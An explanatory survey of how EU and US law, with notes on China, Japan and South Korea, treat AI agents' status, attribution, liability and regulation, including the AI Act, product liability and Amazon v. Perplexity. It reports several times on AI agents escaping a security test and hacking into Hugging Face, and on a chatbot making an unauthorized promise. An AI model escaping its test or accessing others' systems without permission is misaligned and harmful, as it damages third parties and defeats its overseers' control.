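# How countries' laws differ on AI agents, and whether developers can exploit the differences

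## What the law must decide about an AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code, with little human direction. A chatbot gives a traveller a list of flights to choose from, while an agent books the seat and pays. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) distinguishes language models, which people use as tools for narrow tasks, from agents, which plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025, for jobs such as ordering groceries and booking restaurants. In July 2026, agents from the same company got out of a security test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Farrar recounts in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026).

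Developers, the businesses that build and supply a model or agent, sell across borders, but the law on who is responsible for an agent is national. The European Union, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea each have their own rules, many dating from 2025 and 2026. A common worry is that these differences will lead developers to run risky agents from whichever country has the weakest law.

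The term "AI agent" has little legal meaning. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, EU law does not define it. The AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, still covers agents because they fit its definition of an AI system and typically contain a general-purpose model. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several agents that divide up a task and work on it together over long periods. Each additional agent adds a step that a court must trace between a person's instruction and the loss someone else suffered.

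Courts attach acts to persons. A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, which in practice means a human being or an organisation such as a company. An agent does things that persons do, like placing orders, yet there is nobody there whom a judge could order to pay. None of the five legal systems treats it as a person:

- In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of judge-made law that Kolt quotes, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".
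- In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in January 2026 that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights", in the words that City News Service, a Chinese news site, reported.
- South Korea's Civil Act gives legal capacity only to natural and legal persons, and AI is neither. Managing IP's *Can AI be named as an inventor in Korea?* sets out that reasoning, which underlay the country's refusal to accept an AI as an inventor.
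- In Japan, a sort of corporate personality for AI exists only as a proposal, according to Kitahama Partners' *AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter* (2026).
- The EU's AI Act regulates agents as systems that a business supplies or uses.

### One accident, four questions

Suppose a developer in one country builds a purchasing agent, which is hosted on servers in a second country. The deployer, the business that puts the agent to work, is a company in a third country that owns the agent and offers it to shoppers. A customer in a fourth country asks the agent to buy one replacement battery for an electric bicycle and sets a limit of $200. The agent orders forty batteries of the wrong voltage for $6,000 from a seller who doesn't accept returns. The customer installs one anyway, and it catches fire and burns the customer's hands and kitchen.

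The case is invented, but agents have made smaller mistakes of the same type. In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist reported that OpenAI's agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs, one of several mishaps that Desai and Riedl cite in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026).

After the accident, the law must decide the agent's status, meaning whether the agent itself can owe anything. It must also decide attribution, meaning whether the agent's act is treated as the act of some person or company. If the order for forty batteries counts as the customer's order, the customer owes the seller 6,000 dollars. The third issue is liability, or who pays for the burns, the kitchen and the wasted money. A regulator might also ask what the developer and the company had to do before they released the agent, such as testing whether it respects a spending limit.

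People often confuse these questions. Air Canada, for example, used an argument about legal status to contest its liability. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. Before a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and ruled against the airline, as Desai and Riedl recount.

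The Hangzhou court also refused to treat the software as a legal subject, but in that case the company won. In June 2025, a user asked an AI app about university admissions. The app gave a wrong campus address, insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan (about 14,000 dollars) if it was wrong, and suggested suing in Hangzhou. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan. On attribution, according to Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that the promise did not express the developer's own intent and so did not bind it. On liability, she says, the court treated generative AI as a service and not a product, so the user had to prove fault and not just an error. Neither side appealed.

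The Air Canada and Hangzhou tribunals agreed that software is not a person but disagreed about who bears the loss, so that rule cannot decide such cases. The facts did differ, since Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own terms to its own customer, while the Hangzhou app got somebody else's address wrong.

For now, people harmed by an AI agent can seek compensation only from a human or a company. Some scholars would reopen the question of whether agents should have legal status of their own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that in an economy with billions of AI actors, the law will need to be able to hold agents themselves accountable, which first requires a way to tell one agent from another.

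### Why the word "agent" creates no legal agency

In law, agency is a relationship in which one person, the agent, can create legal relations between another person, the principal, and third parties. For example, an employee who signs a supply contract for a firm binds the firm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the two main ways an agent can bind a principal. The agent may have actual authority, which the principal grants expressly or by implication. Or the agent may have ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably rely on authority that the principal may never have granted.

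Agents often rely on implied authority in everyday tasks. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services that charge $100 and $75. The boss did not mention price, but a reasonable assistant could believe that the urgency justified the expense, so the choice was probably within the assistant's authority.

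All this requires two persons who agree to it. Under the *Restatement*, the principal must assent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must consent. Software is not a person and cannot consent, so a company does not appoint a legal agent by calling its product one. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026), Adrian McCullagh therefore calls "AI agent" a functional and technological label.

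Kolt reports an apparent consensus on this point, but the *Restatement* states its rule only for the "present", and several scholars argue that a business which uses a computer as it would use a human agent should be subject to the same law. A serious objection to their argument is that principals do not answer for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman points out, agency law stops being useful just where autonomous software becomes most troublesome.

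If a human buyer with a 200-dollar limit had placed the 6,000-dollar battery order, they would have exceeded their actual authority, and the seller would need to show that the customer had led it to believe the buyer had that authority. If the software is only an instrument, like a keyboard, the seller can argue that the order is the customer's own. Treating the software as a legal agent could therefore give the customer more protection and the seller less.

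*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that much of this debate also relies on the common law, the judge-made tradition of England and the United States, and leaves out civil-law systems, which start from written codes. China, Japan, South Korea and most EU countries have civil-law systems. Kitahama Partners find no established theory in Japan even on whether a contract binds a user whose AI agent made it without authorization.

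### Who pays, and what must happen before release

Under fault liability, a person must pay for harm only if they caused it carelessly or intentionally. Japan's economy ministry (METI) says in its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) that a defendant was careless if they could have foreseen the damage and violated a duty to avoid it. The claimant must also have suffered damage to an interest that the law protects.

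One of the ministry's hypothetical cases applies the test to an agent. A business that sells online courses uses an agent for customer support. The business's records list a course as ineligible for a public subsidy, but the agent, using general information from the internet, tells a customer that the course qualifies, and the customer enrols. The seller's liability depends largely on whether it built and ran a sound process around the agent, for example by passing such inquiries to a human. The developer's liability depends on whether it designed the agent adequately and explained the risks clearly. A seller that took reasonable measures may owe nothing, even though the agent's answer was wrong.

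Strict liability removes that defence by making a party pay for harm even if it was not careless. The form most relevant to software is product liability, under which the victim must show that a defect caused the harm but need not prove negligence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, while Chinese courts, as the Hangzhou case showed, class generative AI as a service. The same flawed program can therefore fall under strict liability or negligence rules, depending on whether a country classes it as a product or a service.

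This choice matters a good deal for agents because fault can be so hard to find. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes a person giving a task to an agent that divides it among thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. METI adds that often only developers and deployers hold the relevant records. A fault rule protects careful developers from liability, but it requires victims to prove carelessness with evidence that the other side holds.

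Liability is even harder to assign when an agent is hacked. McCullagh argues that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable for a hijacked system only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk. That leaves some victims without compensation, and McCullagh thinks legislators should consider strict liability or compulsory insurance. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which Jason Allen and Florian Gamper propose different rules for different systems. The law might require fault, impose strict liability or ban a system, depending on how transparent, supervised and predictable it is.

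Weinstock and two colleagues look instead to medieval English animal law, which distinguished dogs with owners from wolves. They compare a high-risk AI system to a wolf if nobody identifiable is responsible for it. Strict liability would be little help with such a system, because it also requires an owner to sue.

The type of loss also matters. The burns are personal injury, and the ruined kitchen is property damage. The 6,000 dollars is pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from personal injury or property damage, and many legal systems compensate it less readily.

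Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, but a regulator can enforce duties before release even against a developer whose agent has never hurt anyone. According to the European Commission, the AI Act has required agents that interact with people to meet transparency rules since August 2026, and high-risk agents will face further safety requirements from December 2027 or August 2028. The two kinds of rule can affect each other. In the view of Japan's economy ministry (METI), a business that takes reasonable measures in line with the government's AI guidelines is less likely to be found negligent.

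### Regulatory arbitrage and the choice of place

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that weaker rules apply, without changing the activity or who is exposed to it. The idea comes from finance. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, traces it to the difference between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, repeats the example of a company that would be better run as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, while its business stays the same. Firms can also do this within one country by changing the legal category of what they do. For example, a developer could sell an agent as a service where only products carry strict liability.

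Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe companies that leave a market altogether, as Google and Meta did in China. Leaving is not arbitrage, because it changes who is exposed. The three scholars do apply the word to companies that shift operations to the United States in search of a more permissive environment, but under the stricter definition, shifting operations is not enough. A developer that moves its offices to Texas and keeps selling to the same Europeans gains from the move only to the extent that the weaker rules then govern those sales.

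A developer can choose where to incorporate, which may take little more than paperwork. It can train its model wherever it finds enough chips and electricity, and rent servers in another country. It can also choose where to sell, though it loses the customers in any country it leaves out. It has little control over where anyone its agent harms lives.

Facebook ran into this limit. Pollman relates that, ahead of the EU's strict privacy law of 2018, the company changed its terms so that its US headquarters took over from its Irish office in handling the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe. Users in the EU stayed under EU law.

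Agents make the victim's location even harder to control, because an agent with internet access can harm people who never dealt with its owner. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. In the battery case, the developer and the company could move their headquarters and servers to permissive jurisdictions (places with weaker rules than the places the activity affects), but the fire would still break out in the customer's kitchen. Whether the move helps them then depends on whether the customer's home courts will apply their own law to a foreign business, and whether anyone can collect what those courts award.

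## The European Union: agents as regulated systems and as products

Two EU laws matter most to people who build, use or are harmed by AI agents. The AI Act lists what developers and deployers must do before an agent is released and while it runs. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers who must pay when a defective product injures people or damages their property. The Act binds companies directly, including foreign ones that sell in the EU. The Directive takes effect in each of the 27 member states only when that state writes it into national law, which it must do by 9 December 2026. Neither law settles whether an order placed by an agent counts as its user's order, which is left to national contract law.

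### Why the AI Act covers agents without naming them

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Software that reads a shop's web page and decides to order a battery fits that definition. The European Commission adds that an agent usually has an interface, which the Act treats as a component of a system rather than of a model alone. The Commission still describes its views on agents as preliminary and has invited bids to evaluate their safety and security.

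The EU has separate rules for the model inside an agent. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than roughly 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or audio. The most capable of these models fall into a stricter group, models with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce the dangers. A model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether the Commission puts it in that group.

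Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the code requires every signatory with such a model to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also test how the model behaves when it has tools and pursues a goal over time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the 24 signatories, but Meta has refused to sign.

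The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reportedly received requests from the Commission for information about their compliance. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents.

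### One shopping agent, four risk classes

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* describes the law's four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. An agent's level depends mainly on the use its developer intends. The shopping agent from the battery accident could fall into any of the four levels.

An agent would be illegal if it manipulated people into harmful purchases, or exploited a customer's age or disability to do so. These are two of the nine practices the AI Act bans, and the Commission considers them particularly relevant to agents. Developers may need to build in safeguards even if they never intended the agent to manipulate anyone, because the bans can cover harm that was reasonably likely.

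Most of the Act's duties apply to the next category, high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need an outside safety check, such as surgical robots, or if it is such a product itself. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears on a list covering eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. Shopping is not on the list, so an agent that buys batteries is not subject to the high-risk duties, even if it can spend thousands of dollars without supervision.

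The developer's own advertising can change that. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses of a multi-purpose system count as intended if its instructions, contracts and sales materials present it as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements promote it. If the developer sells its shopping agent as an assistant for any office job, and the agent could foreseeably rank job applicants, it is high-risk under the draft from the day it goes on sale.

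If a developer sells an agent only for shopping and a deployer uses it to rank applicants, the deployer takes over the developer's legal duties. The original developer must still help, for example by supplying technical documents and explaining known failures, unless it clearly prohibited adapting the system for a high-risk use.

The draft also blocks some ways around the rules. Adding a human who approves each ranking doesn't lower the risk class, since the agent's purpose stays the same. Splitting the job among several small agents doesn't help either, because the European Commission would treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system. An exemption covers narrow or preparatory tasks, as long as the system doesn't profile people. According to Mayer Brown, fetching relevant data for a recruiter could qualify, but recommending a candidate would not. None of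 these interpretations is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

In its original job, the shopping agent would probably count as limited risk, which mostly means transparency duties. Guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2026 require an agent to disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Developers must make this the default wherever contact with people is reasonably likely. An agent that emails a shop assistant about batteries would have to name its customer. If the agent only compared prices on websites and dealt only with its informed user, the Act would impose very few duties on its developer.

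### The Digital Omnibus and the wait for high-risk rules

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Under the original Act they would have started in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers delayed the rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A developer that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still writing the rest.

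The delay matters for agents already on sale, because a privately operated high-risk system that enters service before the new dates comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for as long as its developer makes no significant design changes. Avoiding such changes would be awkward when models go out of date within months, but the exemption still gives developers a reason to launch early.

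### A law designed for conventional systems

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits older AI better than agents because it assumes that a developer can define a system's limits at release, that the system's risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among the companies involved.

Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office, where Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better there. Those results predicted very little about how the same system would do at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

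EU law requires high-risk systems to be accurate and consistent, but an agent's accuracy can be hard to measure. A developer can measure the accuracy of an image classifier because someone knows what is in each picture. But an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and there may be no single correct decision to measure it against.

Human oversight raises similar problems. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. But agents may act too fast for anyone to follow, and stopping an agent does not undo a purchase it has made or recall an email it has sent. The Act requires developers to build in controls or specify them for the deployer, but it does not clearly require the deployer to implement the specified measures.

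The company that trained the model understands it best, while the deployer knows where the agent works and which tools it has. A developer must report a serious incident once it can establish a causal link to its system, which is difficult when the model, the tools and the settings all played a part. Supervision is also divided. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office oversees models. The AI Office also supervises the whole system when the same company built the system and its model.

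Most developers also classify their own systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not clearly classify almost 40 percent of 106 AI uses. That study dates from March 2023, before the Act was final, and the draft guidelines may have clarified some of those cases.

Jahangir recounts that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, maintained in October 2026 that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Nobody can yet check this in practice, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. But the critics have the stronger argument about the Act's text. They mostly analyse an agent that is high-risk and also runs on one of the most capable models, so they are testing the Act where it is strongest. The Act regulates the shopping agent much more lightly, because it classifies the agent by its purpose and hardly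 at all by how much money it can spend unsupervised.

### Software as a product

The AI Act does not give an injured person a claim for damages. The main EU law for such claims is the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces rules from 1985 and extends manufacturers' strict liability to software, including AI. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, which is the corrected start date.

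Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Developers update agents so often that many existing ones could soon come under the new rules.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article from a French AI news site, explains that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes, even if another company wrote the software. As long as a manufacturer still controls the software, it is also liable for defects that appear after the sale, including those that result from a failure to supply security updates.

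Even under strict liability, an agent's mistake may not lead to compensation. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so an agent can give a wrong answer without being defective. A claimant who has never seen the agent's code or logs will also find it hard to prove a defect and its link to the damage.

The Directive therefore makes evidence easier to get. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court can also require the evidence in an understandable form, which would be useful when the raw record is a log of several million steps. Such disclosure is a big change in countries where parties to a lawsuit traditionally see few of each other's documents. If the manufacturer refuses to comply with the order, the court presumes that the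 product was defective.

Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes further presumptions:

- A court may presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use.
- It may presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
- It may presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant still faces excessive technical difficulty after disclosure and shows that the defect or the link is likely.

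If an agent asked to tidy up a laptop deletes ten years of family photographs, the malfunction is obvious and lost files are the damage one would expect from it, so the owner might never need to explain what went wrong inside the model. If an agent managing a patient's medication gradually shifts the doses, the malfunction is less obvious, and the patient would probably need the rule on technical difficulty. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions with its own evidence.

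The two EU laws are connected because a court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred. Once the high-risk rules apply, a developer that breaks them could be fined, and its victims could find it easier to win in court.

Developers can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Agents' behaviour can surprise even their makers, so this defence fits AI unusually well and lawyers will surely try it. It may not work often, because the test is the general state of knowledge, not what one company knew.

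### Which losses count

The Directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The previous 500-euro deductible for property damage no longer applies (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Whether a victim can claim for pain and suffering depends on national law.

According to the Directive's preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. After the battery accident, the customer could therefore claim for the burns and the damage to the kitchen but not for the $6,000. In a real example from ActuIA, JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses that its AI agent causes, and the Directive does not change that.

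It also does little for businesses, because only individuals can claim. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used professionally. If agents broke into a European company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the company would have to rely on other laws.

These limits made sense for products such as kettles and cars, which mostly harm people physically. An agent that buys, books and trades will more often lose somebody's money, so strict liability in Europe is weakest for financial loss, the harm that agents seem most likely to cause.

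Free and open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, falls outside the Directive if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts an agent's code online therefore isn't liable under the Directive. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells is liable for defects in the code, and it can't pass the claim on to the volunteer. A developer that gives software away in return for users' personal data is generally acting commercially, so it can still be liable. The AI Act has a narrower exemption, which spares developers of open-source models some paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk.

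### Transposition, a few days before the deadline

According to Reed Smith's count in August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the Directive into national law. Twelve more states had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Another seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress.

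Some states will have finished since then, but others will be late. In Austria, consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky reported that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies, victims in a late country will generally have to sue under the old law. The courts there must still interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

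Even after every state has implemented the Directive, the law will still vary across the EU. States mostly may not go above or below the Directive's level of protection, but it leaves them some choices. Finland gives manufacturers no defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable defect in an agent. Finland and Sweden have also proposed softer wording for the rule on technical difficulty, which would help claimants. Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows this, and courts may have to decide.

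### Two abandoned ideas and the gap that remains

In February 2017 the European Parliament considered a different approach when it asked the Commission to study a long-term legal status for robots that would make the most sophisticated ones "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed such a law. By October 2020 Parliament had reversed its position and declared that AI systems did not need legal personality.

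The AI Liability Directive got further, reaching a formal proposal by the Commission in 2022. It would have helped people who sue under fault rules by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

A business, a person who loses only money, or a job applicant whom an agent rejects because of her sex must therefore rely on contract law, discrimination law or national fault rules, without those common aids to proof. The withdrawn directive would have helped them prove claims that national law already allowed, but it would not have given them new rights to compensation. A country whose law did not compensate pure economic loss could have kept that rule.

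Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to bring the rules back. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members want a new liability act, and that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

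Van Sparrentak also wants a new act to cover testing and development. That might matter in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents escaped from a test. The Product Liability Directive applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, and an agent that escapes before release may not meet either condition.

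## The United States: courts, state laws and a contested federal role

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. American courts apply older law to agents, including contract, negligence, consumer protection and anti-hacking law, much of it state law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told companies in a January 2025 legal advisory that the state's existing laws apply to AI.

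Negligence law is broad enough to cover agents that nobody had imagined when judges developed it, but developers often learn the rule only after somebody has sued. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

### Contracts that software makes

American contract law has had rules for automated deals for a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person, or with another program even if no human knew of the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from refusing to enforce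 a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it.

Neither law fully settles who is bound by a contract that a program makes. E-SIGN protects the contract only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and it leaves the test for attribution to other law. UETA's official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool and generally holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

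On that reading, the order for forty batteries probably counts as the customer's. UETA lets individuals cancel some mistaken orders, but not when their own software made the mistake, as it did here. The individual must have made the mistake while dealing with someone else's program, and that program must have given them no chance to correct it.

The customer would have to rely on the older law of mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corporation* (2001), California's Supreme Court released a car dealer from a sale after a newspaper misprinted the price of a used Jaguar, because enforcing a price that far below the intended one would have been unconscionable. The battery customer could argue that enforcing the order would also be unconscionable, or that the seller should have noticed that forty batteries was an odd order for a household. The second argument is weaker when the agent's mistake is a more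 ordinary one.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, a federal appeal court faced the related question of who counts as the user when an agent uses a website. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

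Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and its California counterpart, the CDAFA. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to show under the federal law that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization and obtained information from it, causing at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

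The district court thought Amazon would probably succeed, reasoning that customers could not authorize Perplexity to enter Amazon's systems if Amazon had refused. On 9 March 2026 it ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out while the case continued.

On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, cancelled that order. The lower court had focused on permission, but the appeal judges asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges took that word to mean a person and classed the Assistant as a tool, "however advanced", so they concluded that the user had accessed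 Amazon's computers.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to point the other way, since the same court had held a company liable for its activity on Facebook. But that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the judges had assumed that this was access without examining the point. The Ninth Circuit also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation might have made criminals of ordinary people who shop with an AI browser.

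The judges kept the decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They were predicting the outcome of an unfinished case, and they considered only the two hacking statutes, so Amazon can still bring claims in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) or contract. The result might also differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website directly from its developer's servers.

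Under the second of those limits, the court's reasoning might not have protected OpenAI's Operator, which ran in a browser on the company's own servers. Two agents could buy the same battery from the same shop, and only the developer that ran the browser on its own servers would risk a hacking claim. Developers now have a legal reason to route agents through users' computers.

The ruling may also move risk onto users. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments below McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against its customers, who may not know they need permission to shop with an agent.

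### Negligence and product liability

American negligence cases depend heavily on foreseeability. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen that general kind of harm, and they do not require it to have predicted the exact sequence of events. This helps people injured by agents, because an agent's individual steps may be surprising even when the danger is familiar, such as a bad purchase by an agent that has been given a credit card.

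Foreseeability is harder to establish when another person's decision comes between the AI and the injury. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The province argues that the company could have prevented the shooting by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

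Plaintiffs are also trying strict product liability. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is typical in combining strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn with negligence claims on the same two grounds. Lawyers plead both kinds of claim partly because American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a chatbot app (see George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, before a verdict.

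In the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court agreed to coordinate a group of similar lawsuits against OpenAI, despite opposition from two plaintiffs. One was Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT advised the boy on methods (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). The other was First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her case is closer to the problem of agents because she had not used ChatGPT herself.

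All these lawsuits are about what a chatbot wrote, so developers can argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers the output. That argument should be weaker for an agent that empties a bank account or deletes a database.

Even strict liability would not cover the $6,000 spent on batteries. American courts generally don't award tort damages for purely financial loss from a defective product, so buyers have to rely on their contracts, which developers usually write to limit what they owe.

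### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has changed the older law in one respect. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A company in a California court could not argue, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

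The law does not make developers strictly liable. It expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer can't argue that the agent, rather than the company, was responsible, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do. If the agent is unpredictable enough, this argument may give the developer most of the protection that the barred one would have.

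In an early test, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the CDAFA by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing access to them, without permission. It relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

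*Amazon v. Perplexity* may not help OpenAI here. In that case, the judges could point to a shopper who had given the Assistant its task, but OpenAI was running the agents itself. If an agent is only a tool, OpenAI would most naturally be considered its user. State courts can also interpret California's hacking law differently from a federal court.

LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because AB 316 does not remove that requirement. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of a test, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers. LASST, which is not asking for damages, must also show that it was itself injured. Bot Mutiny reports that it relies on the dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing officials and the public about the incident.

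### Three state laws on frontier developers

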